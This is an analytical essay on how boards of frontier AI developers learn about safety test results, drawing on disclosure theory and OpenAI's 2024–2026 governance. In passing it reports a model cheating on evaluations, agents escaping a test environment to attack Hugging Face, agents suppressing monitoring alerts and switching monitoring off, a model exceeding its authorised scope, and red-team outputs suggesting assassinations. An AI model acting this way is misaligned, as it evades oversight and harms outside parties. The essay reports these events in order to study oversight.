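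The register shows directors whether a test produced a conclusive answer, so they don't need to read a transcript. If an answer exists and executives don't report it, directors will suspect that it is bad, much as Grossman and Milgrom describe. Executives therefore gain nothing by withholding conclusive bad results, and those whose tests were inconclusive no longer look as if they are hiding something.

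A real register would have gaps, because staff forget entries or run a quick check that nobody writes down. Smith's lecture gives a condition that shows how much a partly reliable register helps. Let p be the probability, in directors' eyes, that no result exists, and let scores be equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1. Executives then conceal every score below T, where:

p(T − ½) + (1 − p)T²/2 = 0

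With p at 20%, T is about 0.31, so executives conceal roughly the worst third of results. If a register cuts directors' doubt to 5%, they conceal scores below about 0.18, and at 1%, below about 0.09. With each reduction in doubt, executives disclose more of the moderately bad results, but the worst results, which directors most need to see, come out last.

Executives who want to hide something could also adapt to the register. They might label a bad result inconclusive, so the criteria for that label need to exist before the test starts. They might also count test runs only since the latest fix. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* describes a similar tactic, in which someone with a poor trading record pretends that the record is shorter to leave out the worst returns. Dates in the register would expose this, and a missing date can also be informative. *Information Divergence and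 Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning about silence to the age of information. When proving a date takes money or effort, people with fresh information prove it, while people with sufficiently old information stay quiet. A director who sees an undated test result should probably suspect that it comes from an earlier version of the model.

Executives could also choose not to plan a test if they would have to show the board its result. A register can't list tests that nobody proposed, so someone who knows the subject would have to notice that they are missing.

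### Choosing a test that will persuade

Executives who report every result can still benefit from choosing which tests are run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show why in *Bayesian Persuasion*, using the example of a prosecutor who must tell a judge everything an investigation finds but may choose how to investigate. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that implicates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

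In the case of a board, suppose that a model is safe with probability 0.6 and that directors approve a release when they are at least 90% confident of safety. With no information they refuse everything, and with perfect information they approve the 60% of models that are safe. Management can design a test, or fix a reporting rule in advance, that passes every safe model and some unsafe ones. Let s be the share of unsafe models that pass. Directors who see a pass will approve as long as

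0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4s) ≥ 0.9

The largest value of s that satisfies this is one in six. Approvals rise to 0.6 + 0.4/6, or about 66.7%, and one approved model in ten is unsafe. In the network break-in example, a limit of 500 commands could have this effect if one unsafe model in six ran out of commands before succeeding.

Management can't get more models approved without losing the directors' trust in a pass. The directors initially believe that a model is safe with probability μ₀, here 0.6. Their beliefs after seeing the result must average μ₀, whatever the test. Here a third of models fail, and directors are certain that those are unsafe. The other two thirds pass, and directors are 90% confident that those are safe, so the average is ⅓ × 0 + ⅔ × 0.9 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this requirement is the only limit that rational updating places on someone designing the test.

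Directors gain nothing from such a test. A 90% standard implies that they consider releasing an unsafe model nine times as bad as releasing a safe one is good. Out of 90 models, they would approve 54 safe ones and 6 unsafe ones. The benefit is 54 and the harm is 6 × 9, also 54, so they would do equally well by refusing every model. Perfect information would have given them the benefit of 54 without the harm. A stricter standard reduces management's advantage. If directors demand 99% confidence, approvals fall to 60.6%, just above the 60% of models that are safe.

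Kamenica and Gentzkow assume commitment, meaning that the sender can't change the test or distort the result after seeing it. Without commitment, management would also want to pass the five in six unsafe models that the test would fail. Directors who expected this would learn nothing from a pass, so they would remain 60% confident that the model was safe and would refuse. Kamenica and Gentzkow think the assumption is reasonable where the law requires disclosure, where an organisation follows fixed procedures, or where outsiders can see that a study is under way and check the result. Their clearest example is medical research, where the main journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone.

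AI developers only partly fit the assumption. A published safety framework with written test procedures partly commits a developer, but management can usually revise it. Evaluators also make important choices after seeing the runs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the invented team did with its seven disputed runs. Kamenica and Gentzkow get the same outcome when the sender sees the result privately and may conceal it, provided that the audience knows which test the sender chose and that whatever the sender reports is verifiable.

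If directors don't know that, management can mislead them by secretly repeating a test. Suppose management runs the same test up to five times on each model and reports only a pass. If the runs are independent, about 60% of unsafe models (1 − (5/6)⁵) will pass at least once. Directors who believe that each model had a single run will approve 84% of all models. They will think 90% of the approved models are safe, but only about 71% will be. Management gains far more this way than the 6.7 percentage points it could gain through careful design. Recording every run in a register would remove this gain.

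Management might instead show directors the first test openly and run the others in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei study this situation in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026). In the example with a 90% standard, secret follow-ups would be useless, because a model that has openly failed is certainly unsafe. They become useful when directors have a middle option. Suppose directors keep a model in-house if the probability that it is safe is below one third, allow a full release if it is above two thirds, and allow a limited release in between. The first test puts the probability at one half, so they allow a limited release. Management then secretly runs a decisive test and reports it only if the model proves safe. A good result turns the limited release into a full one, and after a bad result the release stays limited, so long as directors suspect nothing.

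Directors who suspect selective reporting will trust the first test less, which may leave management worse off than if it could have promised to stop testing. Dai and colleagues find that this harm comes from directors' uncertainty about how many further tests management can run. If directors know the maximum, management can prove that it has hidden nothing by running exactly that many tests and disclosing them all, even if the tests are worthless. A complete register of tests would settle the question more cheaply.

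Dai and colleagues were motivated by the drug industry, where companies register trials before a drug's approval but can run others afterwards. Merck, for example, delayed the release of data from later trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Dai and colleagues also observe that falsifying results is less common than hiding or delaying them and usually brings harsher penalties. If the same is true of AI developers, safeguards that only catch false statements would miss most of the problem.

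### Why a stricter board may hear less

Directors both advise and monitor chief executives. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) examines how this affects a chief executive's willingness to share information. If he shares what he knows, the board can advise him better, but it can also monitor him more intensively. He may tell an independent board less because it is a tougher monitor. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best arrangement.

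A strict board can stop fewer doubtful launches than a lenient one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a chief executive gains 2 from directors' advice about a doubtful test result and loses 10 if they block the launch. A lenient board would block one such launch in ten if it knew about the result. His expected loss is 1, which is less than he gains from the advice, so he tells the board. A strict board would block four in ten, which raises his expected loss to 4, so he keeps quiet. The lenient board stops 10% of the doubtful launches. The strict board would stop 40% if it got the result from someone else, but it stops none because it never learns that the launches are doubtful.

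A developer that relies on voluntary briefings could therefore lose information by appointing more demanding directors. The same goes for any safeguard that executives can choose not to use, such as a rule that they bring "significant" concerns to the safety committee when they alone decide what is significant. Safeguards that don't depend on the chief executive's goodwill, such as a register or a reporting line from the evaluators, should become more valuable as the board becomes stricter, so it would make sense to set those up before asking directors to be tougher.

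The effect may be weaker than the numbers indicate. If a strict board knows a result exists, it can hold the chief executive's silence against him, so he gains much less by keeping quiet. Directors with expertise, such as Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano at the OpenAI Foundation, also give more useful advice, so executives have a reason to consult them. A friendly board that is best for ordinary business decisions may not be best when outsiders would bear most of the harm from a bad launch.

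Adams and Ferreira also compare single boards with dual systems. A developer could separate advice from oversight by letting executives discuss a worrying result with experts who have no vote on the launch. Executives might speak more freely to them. But the directors who can stop the release would be better informed only if the experts could pass the information on, and then executives would have the same reason to keep quiet as before.

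### Control over the agenda and the clock

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) is the classic account of how control over an agenda affects a decision. An official proposes a public budget, and voters can either accept it or fall back on the existing arrangement. Voters will accept a proposal that is only slightly better for them than the fallback, even if it isn't what they want most, so a worse fallback allows the official to ask for more.

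Suppose directors want to delay a launch by four weeks for more testing, while management wants no delay. The board paper offers only immediate approval, and if directors refuse, they cannot reconsider until their next meeting in 12 weeks. Launching now misses their ideal by four weeks and waiting 12 weeks misses it by eight, so they approve. If they could meet again in six weeks, refusing would miss their ideal by only two weeks, and management would have to offer a delay of at least two weeks to win their vote. Nobody conceals a test result in either case, but the directors' choice depends on what happens if they refuse. Executives can make refusal more painful by promising customers a launch date before the meeting. Directors can protect themselves by asking for a second option in the paper, or by agreeing in advance to reconvene quickly if they refuse.

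Directors' limited time also affects which facts they see. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favourable items. A sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item shown. That inference may tell a board very little. If the invented company's directors have time for five of the forty evaluations, management can show them five in which the model broke no rules. The directors can correctly infer that the other 35 results are no better, but this would be true whatever the model did in them, so the directors learn nothing about the server repair.

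Directors learn more when someone other than management chooses the five results. A random selection would include the server evaluation one time in eight. If directors asked for the five worst results, they would see it every time without needing more minutes, provided they had some way to check that these really were the worst. They have no time to ask for this when the board papers arrive late.

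### What directors do in recorded meetings

There is little direct evidence of how often directors push back. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, used the minutes of board and committee meetings at eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a substantial stake. They classified the issues that came up and recorded how directors dealt with them:

| What the minutes recorded | Frequency |
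|---|---|
| The issue concerned supervision of management | 67% of issues |
| Directors received only one option | 99% of issues |
| Directors disagreed with the chief executive | 2.5% of the time |
| Directors asked for further information or an update | 8% of issues |
| Directors took an initiative of their own | 8.1% of issues |
| Directors did at least one of the last two things or did not vote with the chief executive | 63% of meetings |

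Boards that almost always receive a single option are in the position that Romer and Rosenthal describe, and directors who ask for more information on about one issue in twelve are unlikely to catch many omissions by chance. The last figure is more favorable to these same boards, since in most meetings directors did more than approve what management proposed.

The 8% is hard to interpret. Directors may ask few questions because they have good papers, lack time, or don't know what is missing. It is just as hard to tell why open disagreement is rare, since a chief executive who expects opposition can change or withdraw a proposal before the meeting. Whoever writes the minutes also decides which questions to record.

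None of the eleven companies was a frontier AI developer, and government ownership may have affected both the agenda and the choice of directors. Even with minutes from AI developers, researchers would find it difficult to work out which kind of board gets better information. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach's survey of research on boards explains that how a company chooses its directors is connected to what those directors do. For example, a developer might appoint demanding safety experts because it had a serious incident. If its board then asked more questions than other boards, a researcher couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to the directors and how much to the incident.

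For each release decision, a better study would compare the board paper and minutes with a complete list of the tests that existed at the time. It could then count how often directors asked about something the board paper had left out. Outside researchers would need all three records from the same company.

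## What boards at the leading developers receive

Outsiders have to infer what directors receive mainly from company announcements. Since 2024, OpenAI has announced who briefs its Safety and Security Committee, which regular reports the committee gets and what it can do about a release. These announcements describe how the committee is supposed to work, but there is much less evidence of what it did about any particular model.

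### OpenAI's committee before and after September 2024

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Bret Taylor as chair and Sam Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman as the other directors. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. Five OpenAI employees also sat on the committee, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of safety systems and alignment science. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts, including Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity official.

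A director on that committee could ask the head of preparedness directly about a test result. But Altman was a member too, and an employee might reasonably hesitate to contradict the chief executive in front of other directors.

In September 2024 the company announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee of the board. Zico Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) does not list Altman, Taylor or any of the five staff members as members.

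The change removed management from the committee, but it also left the committee relying on management for its main account of each new model. The committee would be "briefed by company leadership" on the safety evaluations for major releases. The heads of the safety teams were no longer members, so they might no longer be at these briefings to point out anything the executives left out.

OpenAI did promise the committee other sources of information, though it left many of the details open:

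| Question | What OpenAI announced in September 2024 | What the announcement left open |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the information? | Company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations for major releases | Who drafts the briefing, and whether the evaluators check it |
| What do directors get? | The committee gets regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. The full board gets periodic briefings | How detailed the reports are, and whether they cover dropped tests and dissent |
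| When do they get it? | Regularly or periodically | How long before a release |
| Can they question staff? | The committee has regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams | Who picks the representatives, and whether executives attend |
| Can they see raw evaluation data? | Not mentioned | Whether the committee can ask for transcripts and logs |
| Can they stop a release? | The committee and the full board can delay one until the company has dealt with safety concerns | Whether the committee can act alone, and whether a release needs its approval |

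Contact with staff is probably the most useful item in the table but also one of the vaguest, because very different meetings would count as regular contact. A safety researcher who spends half an hour alone with Kolter can mention the tests that the team had to drop. If an executive chooses the researcher and sits in, the committee may just hear the official briefing again.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave one concrete example. It reported that the committee had reviewed the criteria for judging whether its o1 model was fit for launch and the results of o1's safety evaluations. "Results" could mean anything from a page of scores to a full technical report, and OpenAI did not specify whether the review took place before the release.

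OpenAI also announced that the committee would approve a new safety and security framework with defined success criteria for launches. Approving the framework could matter more than receiving the briefings, because it lets directors settle some questions before anyone has a result to defend. In the invented company, management could choose whether to compare 12% or 0.3% with the threshold. A committee could have removed that choice by ruling beforehand that the threshold applied to each evaluation separately.

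### Power to delay a release

The power to delay a release gives directors less control than a requirement that they approve it, because the launch goes ahead unless they raise a concern, and they can't raise one about a test they don't know about. If their approval is required, they can refuse because they have been told too little. The board in the earlier example did this when it demanded 90% confidence and refused all 52 models whose test results it had not seen.

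The difference may be smaller in practice, because executives who have to brief the committee on every major release would find it awkward to launch while Kolter was still asking questions. But this pressure exists only if the briefing comes early enough and includes information that raises questions.

The power to delay releases also does not cover some of the most serious decisions, which now come earlier. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The harm occurred during testing, so delaying the model's release could not have prevented it.

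The committee's remit also covers the safety and security processes that guide development, and the regular reports are meant to cover future models as well as current ones. Directors may therefore hear about a dangerous model months before launch. However, the announcement commits executives to a briefing before a major release but not before a risky training run.

### The Safety Advisory Group

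Before a safety question reaches the committee, it normally goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of senior OpenAI staff from different parts of the company. OpenAI created the group under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, to help the company's leadership and board prepare for safety decisions. The preparedness team would compile reports that summarised the latest evidence and recommended changes, and would collect proposals for safeguards from other teams.

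*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes a formal hierarchy with the board at the top, but reports that the chief executive appointed the group's members for one-year terms. The people who reviewed the evidence for the directors therefore depended on the chief executive for their positions.

Later documents describe a less direct link between the group and the board. In an account of its voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the group made recommendations to leadership, while the committee oversaw major model releases. Similarly, under the second version of the Preparedness Framework, the group recommends safeguards, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the committee oversees those decisions.

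This suggests that directors usually come in after leadership has taken a position, though it doesn't show that the Safety Advisory Group stopped reporting to them. It therefore matters a great deal whether directors see the group's original recommendation. Suppose the group recommends a month's delay and the chief executive launches anyway. The board paper could accurately state that "leadership approved the release after a review by the Safety Advisory Group", and directors would probably take this to mean that the group had agreed.

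Sending directors every recommendation unedited would expose that kind of disagreement with little extra work. It would help less with disagreements that are never written down. The group's members are themselves company leaders, and they may drop a recommendation that they expect the chief executive to reject. The written recommendation would then match the decision, and the committee could learn of the dropped objection only by talking to the people involved or looking at the evidence they had.

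It makes sense for insiders to do this work because they understand the tests and can call in whoever ran them. The group also had to maintain a fast-track process for emergencies, which part-time directors could hardly run.

OpenAI described its process again on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers risks during research, internal use and public release. According to this account, the committee oversees determinations, which "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

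The word "may" allows determinations that the group never reviews. This could be harmless, because a company that checks its models throughout training presumably makes many small determinations that don't need a panel of senior staff. But it would also allow leadership to make a serious decision without consulting the group. The committee could tell these cases apart if it received a list of all determinations, much like a test register, that showed which ones the group had reviewed.

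It is hard to know how much to infer from one word, particularly since OpenAI was changing its written rules. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The November wording could reflect the new rules, an interim practice or loose drafting.

OpenAI describes its practices in its *Preparedness Framework* and its *Frontier Governance Framework*. It wrote the second document to comply with Californian and European rules. For the European rules, that document is a public summary of a further framework, so outsiders may not be able to read every procedure in full.

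### The 2025 concessions and the two boards

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes a year-and-a-half investigation that included extensive negotiations with the company. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose, prioritise safety and stay in California.

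The structure of the two boards has more direct effects than a promise to prioritize safety, which doesn't by itself determine what executives put in board papers. Kolter and Christiano observe meetings of the Group's board, so they can hear what executives tell its directors about launch dates, customers and revenue. If a safety briefing describes a test as unfinished but the sales forecast assumes a launch next week, someone who hears both can ask about the discrepancy.

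Two boards give less protection when management leaves a result out of what it sends to both, because most directors serve on both boards and the same executives brief them. A second group of directors reading the same summary is no more likely to notice the omission.

The boards' membership changed in the summer and autumn of 2026. Robin Vince, one of two financial executives who joined in July, was to chair the audit committee as OpenAI prepared for a possible stock-market listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*. Christiano, who joined in September, made a bigger difference to safety oversight because he can judge a technical report without an executive interpreting it.

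In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. By that standard, outsiders can't take reassurance from the committee's private work until OpenAI publishes something about it.

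### Anthropic and the other developers

Anthropic's policy requires its board's explicit approval when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' systems pose anyway, so the plan is blocked if the directors do nothing. OpenAI's directors have a broader stated power that covers any release, but they must intervene to stop one.

The argument about other companies has become more important at Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the world could be less safe.

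Directors who vote on such an argument need information about Claude and its competitors, including what rival models can do and how well their safeguards work. Anthropic's executives see rivals mostly from outside, and they can choose which rival to compare Claude with. A model that looks safe beside the least protected system may look much less safe beside the best protected one. Directors could reasonably ask for both comparisons before they approve.

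The risk report is the obvious starting point for that vote, but directors receive it together with the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer that it is adequate. This order saves directors from spending time on a half-finished report, but it also means that the people who want to go ahead may be the first to say whether the evidence is good enough. The board's safety and risk committee could reduce that problem by reading the report, and any internal criticism of it, before hearing the executives' conclusion.

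Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust who attend Anthropic's board meetings can hear the same presentation as the directors, which helps them judge whether the directors ask good questions.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) compared published safety frameworks and found that most providers had no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. They also kept discretion at key decision points, which limited outside scrutiny, and some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Independent oversight can mean things other than a board committee, so this doesn't show that directors receive no information.

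If a framework lets executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, they may also end up deciding whether to put the question on the board's agenda. This is a particular problem at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, whose directors oversee large businesses besides AI models. Directors can avoid it by asking for a report on every model that comes near a threshold, including those that executives judge to be below it.

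### Who decided about Astra

OpenAI slowed down or held back its models several times in 2026, and these decisions should be a good test of whether outsiders can see the board at work. The company's published explanations hardly help:

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who explained it | Role of directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stricter security controls | The company, in an unsigned statement | Not mentioned |
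| 1 September | OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release | The company, in an unsigned statement | Not mentioned |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra | The company, in its safety overview | Not mentioned |
| 28 September | OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Not mentioned in CBS News' report |

According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the August decision followed expert assessments and evaluations over the previous few days, which led the company to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out the Critical level. If executives consulted the committee between that conclusion and the announcement, they had only hours to do so, although they could have warned the directors earlier in the week.

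OpenAI used "we" throughout the statement, which could refer to the evaluators, the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive or the board. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group would recommend and leadership would decide, but the statement doesn't show whether they followed that process. There is better evidence that OpenAI told the government. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release.

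Over the next three weeks, OpenAI also held back some large training runs, and it restarted the biggest on 28 August after introducing new requirements. The committee's 2024 remit gave it oversight of development processes but did not guarantee a briefing before a training run restarted. Directors could therefore have learned of the restart before it happened, through a regular report, or from the public statement of 1 September.

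The decision to release Astra was closer to the committee's stated job. Under the 2024 arrangement, leadership was supposed to brief the committee on Astra's safety evaluations because it was a major release. A briefing is therefore likely, but the statements of 1 and 3 September don't mention one.

In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a large improvement on 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI relied on further layers of protection, including automated classifiers and monitoring, to stop harmful requests that the model accepted. Directors would have had a difficult judgement to make about whether to delay, and would have wanted to know how many attacks got past all the layers together. OpenAI gave no such figure in its statement of 1 September, and it is not known whether the committee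 received one.

GPT-6.1 Astra's case is even harder to interpret. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users. It was also less likely than earlier models to give up when a task became difficult, and Jain described a trade-off between the two qualities.

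Staff clearly raised a problem, and somebody with enough authority acted on it. Jain's explanation is equally consistent with executives deciding alone, the committee forcing the decision on them, or executives deciding first and telling directors later. Management can hold back its own model without a vote, so the delay isn't evidence that the committee used its power. Christiano's presence on the committee by then isn't evidence of that either, even though he publicly held strong views about the risks.

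OpenAI could clear up much of this without revealing anything dangerous. In 2024 it reported in one sentence that the committee had reviewed o1's evaluation results. If it published a similar sentence about Astra, with the date of the briefing and whether the directors had asked for more tests, readers would know whether the directors took part before the decision.

A lawsuit may reveal more information than OpenAI has volunteered. On 16 November 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack, under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control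 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

These are allegations, and the complaint's introduction defines "OpenAI" as the Foundation and the Group together, so an allegation that "OpenAI" knew something is not an allegation that its directors knew. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. If so, executives couldn't have warned the board during the attack, and the directors' ignorance at that point came from poor monitoring. Management could have filtered the information only after executives had it.

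A later discovery raises a similar problem for the committee's regular monitoring reports. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the lawsuit says OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A monitoring report based on those alerts could be incomplete before any executive edited it.

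OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. If the case goes far enough for a court to order fuller disclosure, the state could ask for the committee's papers on the 80 incidents. Those papers would show how many of the incidents directors had heard about and when.

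## Reported cases in which safety information did not reach directors

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave the public no examples. Altman returned within days, and only one of the four, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat. Later statements by the other three and evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI are probably the fullest public account of what an AI developer's management did not tell its directors.

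Musk accused Altman, OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. At the trial in spring 2026, his lawyers used testimony from three former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The insiders were Helen Toner, a former director; Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist and director; and Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer.

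Musk's lawyers had an incentive to pick the most damaging passages. OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a competitor of his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Tabios' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports that a jury rejected the suit in May. The case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict doesn't settle what directors heard in 2022 and 2023.

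### ChatGPT's launch

Toner works on AI policy at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until late 2023, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024). In an interview published in May 2024, she said nobody had told the board in advance about ChatGPT's November 2022 launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she repeated the claim under oath in a video deposition that jurors watched two years after the interview.

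Toner presumably means the outside directors when she says "the board", because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and, as executives, would have known about the launch.

Her claim rests on her own word, which she has now given under oath. A board paper from that autumn that mentioned the launch would disprove it, but a document could hardly prove that nobody told the directors.

One fairly innocent explanation is that executives expected little public interest in ChatGPT and may not have thought the launch worth raising with part-time directors. Software developers had been able to use the underlying model since March 2022, and staff reportedly thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview.

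Directors who don't know about a product launch can't ask what the tests found. If executives expected ChatGPT to attract little attention, they were badly wrong, which is a good argument against letting executives decide which launches are important enough to mention to the board.

### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

Toner's other main claim bears more directly on safety evaluations. She said that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. In the transcript that accompanies Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, she doesn't name the processes or give dates.

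Two episodes in a book by Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, would fit this description. Both involve the Deployment Safety Board, a joint committee of OpenAI and Microsoft that reviewed models before release. Despite its name, it was not a board of directors. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, describes the episodes as follows:

- In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
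- Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors.

Directors who hear that a safety committee has approved all three features will reasonably assume that competent people have examined the evidence on each, and will probably move on to something else. If the committee has actually approved only one, nobody has finished reviewing the other two, and the directors have no reason to ask about them.

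Altman's statement would then have been false, but a lie only if he knew it was false. He might have relied on a colleague who confused "submitted" with "approved". The directors would have been just as misinformed either way. The India test is harder to judge because Microsoft ran it, and OpenAI's executives may have learned of it late. Altman could have left it out of his reports only if he knew about it.

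Hagey relied on insiders. In October 2025, lawyers questioning Sutskever showed him her newspaper article about the firing, for which he had not spoken to her. He confirmed its description of how he had waited for a board that might agree to replace Altman, but denied expecting employees to cheer when it did. Neither detail concerns GPT-4, but his answers suggest that her account is broadly reliable and sometimes wrong about particulars.

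A dated list of the committee's approvals would settle the claim about the three enhancements and show whether Microsoft had permission for the test. Since the committee was joint, Microsoft should have its own copy.

Murati described a similar episode in which Altman was speaking to her, not to directors. She testified that he told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth.

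The model was probably GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. In 2023 Sutskever wrote a memo to directors with a section on what looks like the same incident. In that section, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, another executive. But Sutskever testified that he had heard all of this from Murati and had never asked Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the committee, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said.

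Murati's testimony is therefore good evidence of what Altman told her but weaker evidence of what the lawyers thought. It also shows how a board could get wrong information from an honest person. If directors had asked Murati whether the model needed a safety review while she still believed Altman, she would have repeated what he told her.

### How directors found out

At least one director heard about GPT-4 from an outside tester, Nathan Labenz, who tried the model for OpenAI before its release. In Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls that when he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Late in the project, OpenAI provided a "safety" version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but this version did not refuse when he asked how to kill as many people as possible.

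Labenz took his concerns to a director and urged them to try GPT-4 for themselves. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch because he thought the good would far outweigh the harm. One tester's experience doesn't give a failure rate, but the director could use it to ask management whether the safety version refused what OpenAI expected it to refuse.

Directors also came to doubt Altman over matters outside safety. They were surprised to discover that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Toner said Altman had constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Directors who believe a chief executive has no money at stake have less reason to check what he tells them about a launch.

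Toner said that two executives began in October 2023 to describe experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before, and that they sent screenshots and other documents. She thought that staff feared retaliation. She also complained that the executives had since played down what they had told the board, which Transformer interprets as a reference to Murati, among others. In 2026, however, Murati testified that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government.

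Sutskever described in his deposition how the documents reached directors. He had been discussing Altman with the three outside directors, D'Angelo, Toner and Tasha McCauley. One of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever compiled a 52-page memo with screenshots that came mostly or entirely from Murati. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", which he confirmed at the trial, according to Fortune (2026).

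Sutskever sent his memo about Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to three directors in a disappearing email. He didn't send it to the whole board because Altman was on it, and Sutskever thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions. Staff who write to today's Safety and Security Committee can complain about the chief executive without also sending him the complaint, because the committee's members don't include executives.

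The secrecy made the memo hard to check. Sutskever had named several colleagues whom directors might want to question, but he never discussed questioning them with the other directors and did not know whether anyone had done so. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to those colleagues himself, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." Toner's reason for telling almost nobody was that Altman would do everything he could to undermine the board if he suspected what it was planning.

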